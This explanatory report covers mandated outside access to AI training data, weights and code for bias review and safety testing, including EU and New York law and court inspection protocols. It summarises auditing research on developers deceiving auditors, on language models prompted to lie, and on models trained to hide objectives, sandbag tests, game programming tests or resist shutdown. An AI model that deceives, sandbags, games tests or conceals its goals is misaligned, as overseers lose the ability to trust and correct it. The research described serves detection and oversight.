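# Mandated outside access to AI training data and algorithms for bias review and product-safety testing

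## What does it mean to open an AI system to outside review?

Outside review of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination of the system, or of the material used to build it, by people who do not work for the company that built it. They may be officials, paid auditors, academics or the opposing side's experts in a lawsuit. Some developers invite reviewers in, while others must admit them because a law on discrimination, product safety or privacy imposes an access duty, a legal obligation to let a reviewer examine data, a model, code or records. People still disagree about how much reviewers should see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes auditors who keep asking for more access and companies that resist, citing trade secrecy and privacy.

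### Data, learning code and weights

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the parts of an AI system. A developer sells employers a model that reads CVs and scores each applicant, and the employers interview the highest-scoring applicants. The developer licensed all its training CVs from a job site, along with a record of which candidates got interviews, under a contract that forbids passing copies to others.

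Those CVs and interview records are the training data. The learning code uses them to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. After that, the developer can score new applicants without the CVs, using only the weights and a fairly short program to run them. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes training data, which fits the weights, from validation data, which developers use to tune the learning process, and from testing data, which they keep for an independent check before the product goes on sale.

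People who demand to see "the algorithm" can mean the learning code or the trained model. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, call the first the trainer and the second the screener, and say that lawyers often overlook the difference. The trainer shows which outcome the developer chose to predict and from what information. To find out how a particular applicant will fare, someone has to run the screener, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, nobody can work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code.

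A third thing that could be called the "algorithm" is the untrained model, which Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues describe in *Auditing AI*. It specifies the inputs, the outputs and how the components connect, but has no learned weights. According to the paper, what Twitter released as its "recommendation algorithm" was close to this. An outsider with the untrained model, the training data, the training procedure and the trained model could rebuild the whole system, which is what developers fear.

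### Levels of access

The usual terms come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave them the form that much later work follows.

A reviewer with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to submit the same CV twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the scores.

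White-box access lets the reviewer examine the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a given input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be pandering to its users' politics. If a classifier cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones by looking at the chatbot's internal representations, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any pile of sample conversations. A reviewer could try the same on the CV model and see whether the activations give away an applicant's sex when the CV never mentions it. (A positive result would show that the information is there. Whether the model uses it is a further question.)

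Access to development records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. With it, the reviewer could count how many of the licensed CVs came from women over fifty, and how often employers interviewed them. Such counts could reveal imbalance and past inequality in the training data, which *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) lists among the sources of bias in CV tools.

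Grey-box access covers many arrangements between black-box and white-box access. For instance, a reviewer might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible output, but not the model's weights. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for one such arrangement, in which the reviewer can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. This arrangement is particularly relevant when a developer worries about copying.

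Black-, grey- and white-box access are successive levels, each including the one before it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats access to development records as separate from them. Under this usage, a reviewer with all the CV model's weights may still not see any of the licensed CVs, and access to the CVs does not enable a reviewer to score them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and prompts that a business customer holds. A contract or statute that promises "white-box access" without defining it therefore leaves unclear whether the reviewer can see the training data.

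The level of access a reviewer needs depends on the question. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, suggested in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. Commenters told the agency that judging how criminals might misuse an advanced model could require much more access. Casper and colleagues are less confident that inputs and outputs are enough to detect discrimination, since a system can pass simple statistical tests and still be biased in its underlying reasoning.

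### Who the reviewers are

Reviewers differ in what they may see, and also in who can call them to account if they misuse it.

A regulator must act within the statute that created it and answers to the courts. In the EU, the relevant regulator is usually a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on the market. For hiring in the United States, it is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) describes as the primary regulator of discrimination in recruitment.

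A notified body checks products before they go on sale in the EU. A national authority designates and monitors it, but the company whose product it checks is its customer. A notified body would probably never check the CV model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act last July, lists the kinds of AI system for which notified bodies can seek designation. Apart from AI covered by existing product legislation, the list contains only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance.

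Hired auditors answer by contract to whoever pays them, unless a law adds further duties. United States law does this for financial auditing, where, as Casper and colleagues note, a public oversight board holds all registered auditors to common standards. AI auditing has little like this, and Goyal and colleagues still list the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's problems.

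A vetted researcher answers to a university, its ethics board, and the body that approved the access. NTIA cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Researchers who proceed without approval risk claims for copyright infringement or breach of a site's terms of service.

The litigant's expert works for one side of a lawsuit but under the judge's supervision. A protective order is a court order that limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Under a template from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, an expert may not be a past or current employee of either party or of a party's competitor. Experts sign an undertaking, may use what they see only for that lawsuit,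 and stay bound by confidentiality after it ends.

The remaining group is the general public, which includes rejected applicants, journalists and the developer's competitors. Its members are not accountable to anyone in particular, but they can still be useful reviewers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that never appears in controlled testing, and that no single actor sees everything.

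### Inspection, publication and reproduction

Arguments about "opening up" AI often confuse inspection, publication and reproduction. Inspection means examining material under conditions that its holder or a court sets, with no right to keep or publish it. Publication means making information available to everyone. Reproduction means copying all or part of the data, code or weights. A developer who confuses these may object to publication when a regulator has proposed only inspection.

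A legislature can require the first without the other two, and the EU has done so. Under *Article 74* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, providers (the Act's word for developers) of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. Providers can give this access through an application programming interface (a channel by which one computer queries another) or other remote tools, so the data can stay on their machines. An authority can get source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already exhausted the tests that data and documentation allow or found them insufficient. It must keep whatever it obtains confidential.

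So nothing is published. The article is less clear about copying, since it neither requires a provider to hand over a copy nor forbids an authority from making one. None of this applies to hiring tools yet, because the European Parliament and Council have postponed the high-risk rules for that group of systems until 2 December 2027.

American courts set more detailed rules, because they must decide what an expert may take out of the room. The clearest example is a copyright suit in which newspapers wanted to search data that Microsoft held from the later stages of training OpenAI's models. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) lets the newspapers' experts search it on a secured laptop, in a room that Microsoft chooses, without phones or drives. The experts may write down statistics, such as the number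 of hits for a search, and which files they found, but they may not copy the data into their notes. They must request any limited extracts they want for court papers, and Microsoft then has seven business days to produce them or object.

Authors suing the AI company Anthropic agreed with it on very similar terms, which also cover source code, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) for the federal court in San Francisco. The secured computer comes with the programming language Python and standard statistical packages, roughly what a reviewer would want for counting CVs by age and sex. Nobody in either case was looking for bias, but the arrangement doesn't depend on the dispute being about copyright.

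The New York litigation also shows the other two acts on their own. The same judge ordered reproduction in March 2026, when she required OpenAI to give the opposing side 88 million logs of its models' outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Some months earlier, she had refused to withhold from the public court filings that touched on how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). Her refusal made descriptions of the training public, but not the training data.

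Access granted for inspecting a model can also make it possible to copy it. Cen and colleagues note that someone with unlimited black-box queries could in theory reconstruct a model completely, and suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate. Casper and colleagues add that certain combinations of weights and activations that seem harmless to share may also allow reconstruction.

### Bias review and safety testing

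Bias review examines whether a system treats groups of people differently and, if it does, whether the reason is legally acceptable. Product-safety testing estimates how likely a product is to hurt someone and how severe the harm would be. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of these two quantities.

Bias review and safety testing require different material. To check a CV-screening model for bias, someone must know or estimate applicants' sex or ethnicity in order to compare groups. An engineer testing an AI braking system needs data on road conditions and failure rates, but can often ignore who is in the car. A braking system that fails equally often for everyone is unbiased but still dangerous. A pedestrian detector that overlooks people in wheelchairs is both biased and unsafe. The AI Act allows for this overlap by including both deaths and breaches of fundamental rights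 in its definition of a "serious incident".

Bias review has a second stage that tends to lead back to the training data. US law forbids deciding by a protected trait such as race (disparate treatment) and, under some statutes, using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more without adequate justification (disparate impact). A gap in interview rates between men and women is therefore only a reason to investigate further. Kleinberg and colleagues would next look for the source of the gap. It may come from the outcome the developer chose to predict, the information the model received, the scoring rule itself, or differences between applicants that arose long before they applied. To distinguish these, a reviewer needs a record of how the developer built the model, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store every component, including training data, and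 open it to examination.

### Whose interests are at stake

A rejected applicant in the CV case can't see how other applicants scored. This makes it nearly impossible for them to tell discrimination from bad luck, so applicants depend on a reviewer who can look at many cases together.

Outside review could expose the developer's secrets. Cen and colleagues think that disclosing the training procedure would reveal more of them than disclosing the data or the model. But Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit can make a product more credible to buyers, and *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* says that secrecy also lets employers and software vendors evade responsibility. Even if the developer in this case wanted to open everything to review, the conditions attached to the CVs could prevent it.

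The job site set those conditions because its collection is worth money only while others cannot get it free. Nobody accuses the site of discrimination, and it gains little from a review. But its contract forbids passing copies to others, and the wording leaves it unclear whether an auditor who searches the data in the developer's office has received a copy.

The people who wrote the CVs did so to find work, and each additional reader is another stranger who learns where they live and why they left their last job. NTIA raises the same worry about loan applicants, whose personal data a reviewer may need to find out whether a lending model discriminates. But many of the people whose CVs are in the data will apply for jobs again, quite possibly through this same model, and will want someone to have checked it.

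## What can a reviewer find only with access to data or model internals?

Casper and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that direct access to an AI system can reveal faults that testing its inputs and outputs misses. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a reviewer with only black-box access has to guess which ones matter and may never find the rare one that makes it fail. A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those and leave the underlying fault in place. The reviewer also can't separate the model from the filters around it, which makes it hard to trace a fault to its source. Google took the opposite view in 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. It told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues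 cite this claim as unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues supported this with a survey of technical studies, but they did not compare the same audit at several levels of access. Goyal and colleagues made that comparison for three tasks in November 2026. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. The probe receives whatever information the auditor may have about the target model and returns a verdict. They varied how far into the model the probe's access extended, starting with the final answer and working back through the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represents the auditor's computing capacity.

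They call the number of queries "data", but none of their simulated auditors sees the target's training data.

### Measuring a gap between groups

The first task is the simplest one in a bias review: how far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? For a classifier *f* and a trait *A* with two values, the fairness gap is

|E[*f*(*x*) given *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) given *A* = 0]|,

where E stands for the average. For the CV model, this could be the share of men it puts forward minus the share of women. (The impact ratio, which some bias-audit laws use, divides one rate by the other.)

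Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five input features, adjusting the training so that some had large gaps and others hardly any. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses and estimated the gap. Extra queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

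A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so a reviewer can estimate it from outputs alone. The difficulty is in sampling enough of them, and access to the weights does little to help with that. If a model accepts about half of all applicants, the standard error of the measured gap is about ten percentage points with 50 men and 50 women, and about one point with 5,000 of each.

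Google's position is fairly sound for this task, and a regulator who wants to know only the size of the gap should probably negotiate for query access before access to internals. The developer may still want to limit the number of queries to prevent copying.

The experiment does not address two problems. First, Casper and colleagues worry that a model can have acceptable statistics but biased reasoning. Goyal and colleagues asked reviewers to find only the gap, so a model with no gap but biased reasoning would count as unbiased. Second, the queries and the true gap came from the same artificial population. A reviewer of the CV model would have to know what real applicants look like, because a gap measured on unrealistic CVs could be badly wrong. The developer or the employers hold that information, so even a black-box bias review may need data from one of them.

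### When the company doctors its answers

A black-box test also depends on the company returning honest answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) observes that making a model fairer often reduces performance somewhat for the advantaged group, and that the pressure to be fair comes from outside, through audits, journalism and certification. A company can relieve that pressure by appearing fair without making its model fairer.

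*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a simple way to deceive an auditor. The company keeps one model for its customers and connects the auditor's interface to another, which passes the fairness test. An auditor who has only that interface cannot detect the switch, so the audit's conclusion is sound only for the model behind the interface. The paper proposes comparing the interface's answers with a second source, even an imperfect one. For the CV model, that source might be the scores real applicants received.

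In the second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the developer cheats on individual queries. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and gave the probe two responses to each query, an honest one and a false one that the developer produced by running the model on a different input. To make the substitution hard to spot, they used the nearest input for which the model gave the opposite verdict with about the same confidence.

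They scored the probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of cheating a detector catches against the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area under it is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are right, AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a particular threshold. If cheating is rare, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still produce mostly false accusations.

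With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probes stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. A "no" alone is as consistent with the claimed input as with the substitute, so a probe would have to learn the whole target model to tell them apart. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

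This is the best support in the new results for Casper and colleagues, who had warned of this kind of tampering. Even with the gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.69, though that average includes probes with very few queries.

White-box access would not let a reviewer detect every kind of cheating. In this experiment, the developer hands over genuine activations from the wrong input, and the probe checks for the mismatch. If the developer instead connected the reviewer to a different model, there would be no mismatch to find, because that model would have computed its activations from the reviewer's own query. The reviewer therefore also needs proof that the model provided is the one in use, and that the training data provided is what the developer used to train it.

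### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with openly available weights from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They used a system prompt, an instruction that the user normally doesn't see, to tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. They counted a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

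Here access to internals helped a great deal. A probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 example transcripts reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the model's layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. If that pattern held more widely, a developer could satisfy this kind of reviewer with a narrow form of grey-box access and keep the rest of the model closed.

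That finding did not hold for all four models. On Mistral's model, deeper layers kept helping, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. With the reply text alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral's model to 0.91 on Google's. An access rule calibrated on one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

Goyal and colleagues found a bigger problem when they tried the same probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes did no better than chance on two of the models, and access to hidden layers made detection slightly worse than access to output probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction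 to lie. A reviewer looking for deception will rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the right kind, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a reviewer would achieve in practice.

These results support a narrower claim than the one in Casper and colleagues' title. Access to internals can reveal things that outputs alone do not, but more access is not always better, and for some questions it hardly matters. These experiments leave much of their case untested. White-box access also lets a reviewer calculate which small changes to an input push a model towards failure, while a black-box reviewer has to search by trial and error. The reviewer can also retrain the model slightly to see whether dangerous abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid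 a language model's safety training.

### Searching for an unknown fault

The probes in these experiments were all built to detect something specified in advance. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to identify it without being told what to look for.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, using a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could only query the model through an API, while the successful teams had access to its weights and training data. This suggests that the access helped, but the evidence is a single team's failure.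 The successful teams had both kinds of access, so the comparison can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention a second game, also from 2025, in which the models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, which is called sandbagging. Black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

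With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One makes the target continue raw text outside the chat format, another writes the first words of the target's reply, and the third has the target write the user's side of the conversation. All three use a second AI model to supply a large variety of prompts. The white-box tools did worse, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

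One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, ordinary chat exposed it in 1 run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can label, raised this to 8 runs, while two of the black-box tools reached 15.

That is at least a warning against assuming that a reviewer with the weights will know how to use them, but it is a slightly weaker objection to white-box access than it looks. "Black-box" here includes privileges that a public chat window lacks, such as writing the start of the model's reply, so a developer would have to grant them. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and it often failed to use good evidence. For example, some of the target models cheated at programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder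 flagged features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow this gap.

### Reading the training data

None of the tools in *AuditBench* gave the agent the training data, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to it for future work. These experiments don't measure how much training-data access helps across the full range of real audits. The evidence that it helps comes mostly from individual cases, and the two most instructive are several years old.

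The first involves LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion links to images on the open web, each with accompanying text. Developers used it to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published Thiel's audit of the collection, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). CSAM is child sexual abuse material. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the audit identified more than 1,000 abusive images after checking only part of the collection. The audit used hashing, which reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint that a computer can compare with those of known abuse images. Casper and colleagues note that earlier audits of widely used datasets, by Birhane and others, had also found hateful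 and sexual content that previous users had overlooked.

Reviewers could not have found a thousand files among five billion by querying a model. A generated image shows what the model can produce, but not which pictures it was trained on, because a model can combine things it learned from quite different ones. Reviewers can sometimes extract pieces of training data through an API, but only pieces the model has memorised, which may not include the files they are looking for.

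LAION took its datasets down after the finding, 404 Media reported. Thiel told the outlet that anyone who had downloaded the full collection possessed abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures. According to Fortune (2023), the Observatory wanted people who had built other training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. The reviewers needed nobody's permission to check LAION-5B because it was public. Most commercial training sets are not public, so an equivalent check would need the developer's consent or a legal duty to provide access.

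The second case is about what a model learns to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The score was a prediction of the cost of a patient's care, used as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

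This algorithm would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, notes that it predicted costs equally well for both groups. Submitting the same patient record twice and changing only the race would probably have found nothing either, because the fault was in the choice of outcome to predict. To find it, a reviewer had to know what the score predicted and compare the score with separate evidence of how ill people were.

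The CV model has the same weakness. If the employers in its training data passed over good female candidates, a model that accurately reproduces their decisions will too. A reviewer could see from the development records that "got an interview" was the target. To prove that it was the wrong target, the reviewer would need an independent measure of who could do the job, which the job site may not have.

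*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and said their findings might not apply elsewhere. But this kind of error seems easy to repeat, and looking for it may not require the whole dataset. The later study's method identified the least biased of three possible outcomes (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A developer who won't open the full dataset might agree to share a sample of that size.

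Even a reviewer with all the data may be unable to tell how the resulting model will behave. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read small training sets of about 150 questions and answers and guess which of eight behaviours each set would cause in a model. They excluded four participants who failed an attention check. One set in the wider collection consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

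In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the data did cause. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the training sets cause several of the eight behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%, but much of that came from one answer, resistance to being shut down, which was right for two-thirds of the sets. Ye and colleagues had searched for training sets with surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict. An older language model did worse in *From Data to Behavior* (2026). It failed to spot biases in data such as answers written by a model told to adore Ronald Reagan, even after an explicit warning that training data can transmit traits in this hidden way.

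### Explaining decisions without querying the model

A reviewer who wants to know how the CV model behaves therefore has to run it or study what it has already done. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), published in August, presents a method for the second approach. The usual tools for explaining a decision, SHAP and LIME, alter the input many times and measure how the output changes. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra queries per decision and LIME needs 5,000. Rule of Thumb needs no extra queries and starts from a table of past cases, each with the model's decision.

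The method asks how much each fact about a case should change an observer's guess at the decision. Suppose the observer knows nothing about an applicant except that the CV model rejects most people. The sensible guess is rejection. Learning that this applicant has ten years of relevant experience should move the guess one way, and learning of a long gap in employment may move it the other. Rule of Thumb estimates the size of each movement with the formula

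*C*(*x*) ≈ *F*(*G* + the sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) over the known features *j*).

*C*(*x*) is the model's decision on case *x*, and *G* is the starting guess. Each *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the change in the guess from learning the value of feature *j*, and *F* converts the total into a probability when the decision is yes or no. The formula should work as well as possible whichever features are known, so the software hides features at random while it fits the numbers. The feature that changes the guess most, in either direction, counts as the most important for that case.

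Rawal and colleagues tested a method called Rule of Thumb on Amazon's product rankings, using listings that journalists at The Markup had collected from the site for a 2021 audit. The Markup had no access to Amazon's system, so it trained a model to imitate the system and then explained that model. Rawal and colleagues found that several such models had similar accuracy, between 69% and 72%, but produced different explanations, so Amazon could have blamed an awkward finding on the choice of model. Rule of Thumb worked directly from the listings, without an imitation model. Like the other methods, it identified Amazon's own brand as the most important feature, but it also picked out whether Amazon was the seller, which the explanations of the imitation models had missed.

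The table can include facts that the model was not given. In another test, Rawal and colleagues had a commercial language model select candidates for an IT job from summaries of their CVs, then added race, gender and political orientation to the table. All three had negligible importance. A reviewer could test the CV model the same way if someone had a record of the applicants' sex.

Because the method sends no queries, it also resists one form of manipulation. Other researchers had built models that base decisions on race or gender but appear unbiased when given the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME generate. In each of ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the feature the model actually used as most important in more than 89% of cases. With one exception, SHAP and LIME did so in no more than 5% of cases.

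Rawal and colleagues see a use for this under Article 74 of the AI Act. They read it as giving authorities access to the datasets but normally no right to send the model new inputs. A method that works from fixed data would suit that situation, but Rule of Thumb also needs the model's decision on each case. A training set instead contains the outcomes the model learned from, which in the CV case are the employers' choices. An authority would therefore also need logged outputs, or would have to ask the provider to run the model on the testing data.

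The method identifies features that predict the model's decisions, which is weaker than showing that they cause them. If applicants from one postcode nearly always fail, the postcode will look important even if the model never uses it and rejects those applicants for some other reason. Rawal and colleagues suggest that prediction is sometimes enough, for example in competition cases where the law doesn't require proof of cause. For a discrimination claim, it would more often be a reason to ask for the model itself. If the company supplies the table of past decisions, the reviewer still has to trust that the table is genuine.

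## When do anti-discrimination laws require outside review?

Most anti-discrimination laws forbid discrimination but don't require routine outside review to detect it. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but an employer can use a CV-screening model for years without showing it to anyone. The employer has to give access only after someone complains. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can demand evidence relevant to a formal charge of discrimination, and an applicant who sues can ask the court for it. However, a rejected applicant who can't see how the others scored may never have grounds to complain.

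New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and researchers have studied it closely. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law sets no minimum score, and that an employer may keep using a tool that does badly.

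### What Local Law 144 requires

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered if it meets three conditions. A computer must at least partly determine which inputs matter and how much. The tool must produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The employer must rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

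The law applies to an employer that simply interviews whoever the CV model scores highest, but not to one that uses the same model and gives a recruiter's opinion equal weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

Employers and employment agencies, not the developers of hiring software, must arrange an audit. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of a city's jurisdiction, since few of these developers are likely to be based in New York.

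The auditor must be independent. The rule excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

The auditor then calculates and compares success rates for applicants of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor normally uses "historical data", meaning results from the tool's real use. Several employers can pool their results, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. The auditor may use artificial or other test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.

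Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website that gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's success rate and the ratios between those rates. The summary also gives the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must give applicants ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if there is one, but the employer does not have to offer one.

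An auditor could do all of this with a spreadsheet that lists each applicant's sex, ethnicity and result. In the rule's example, the vendor sends the auditor records from several employers, and the auditor calculates ratios from them. The rule does not entitle the auditor to see the training data, the learning code or the weights, or even to run the model. An auditor may investigate further, but no one has to cooperate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rule leaves open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

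This is less than black-box access because the auditor doesn't choose the inputs. It can be enough to measure a gap between groups, but not to show where the gap came from. Goyal and colleagues found that measuring such a gap depends little on access to a model's internals.

### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose that 400 men and 400 women apply through the CV model, and that 120 of the men and 84 of the women advance to an interview. Their selection rates are 120/400 = 30% and 84/400 = 21%. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's:

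0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, but employers pay close attention to it. The evidence here is fairly strong. If men and women had the same chance of advancing, a gap at least this large would appear in only about 4 of every 1,000 such hiring rounds.

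At a smaller employer, 40 men and 40 women apply, and 12 men and 8 women advance. The rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.67, which looks slightly worse. But chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. If two more women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.83. Local Law 144 does not require a significance test, although a reader who knows some statistics could do one from the published numbers.

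The rule's sample tables have the same weakness. In one of them, a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men ties for the highest success rate because three of them scored above the median. The 20 white men in the table have a success rate of 35%, which gives them a ratio of 0.47. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 are just over that limit.

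Since the CV model produces scores, the auditor would probably have to use the rule's formula for scoring tools, which replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. If 210 of the 400 men and 190 of the 400 women score above the median, the rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, and the impact ratio is 0.90. But the employer could interview only the top 204 applicants. If these were the same 120 men and 84 women as before, the impact ratio for interviews would be 0.70. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that the law's metrics don't reflect how employers use these tools, and employers commonly set cut-offs other than the median.

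### How the law has worked

The earliest evidence comes from interviews with 17 auditors and other experts, conducted between July 2023 and January 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American institute Data & Society. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, put the number of published audits at about 20 by March 2024, in a city with some 200,000 employers. Nobody knows how many of those employers use a covered tool, so these figures don't give a compliance rate. The interviewers found people through published audits and personal contacts, and some auditors declined, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how often they occur.

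The auditors said the data was hard to get, though the calculations were easy. Some employers had never recorded their applicants' sex or ethnicity, and privacy law partly determines whether they may. One company told its auditor that the country is about half male and half female, and assumed that split throughout its selection rates. Another auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be quite aggressive to get the records. Local Law 144 requires employers to have an audit but gives auditors no right to demand data from vendors. Groves wants future laws to include a clear duty to supply that data. Some interviewees welcomed having a standard test and said the law had led some companies to adopt better practices more widely.

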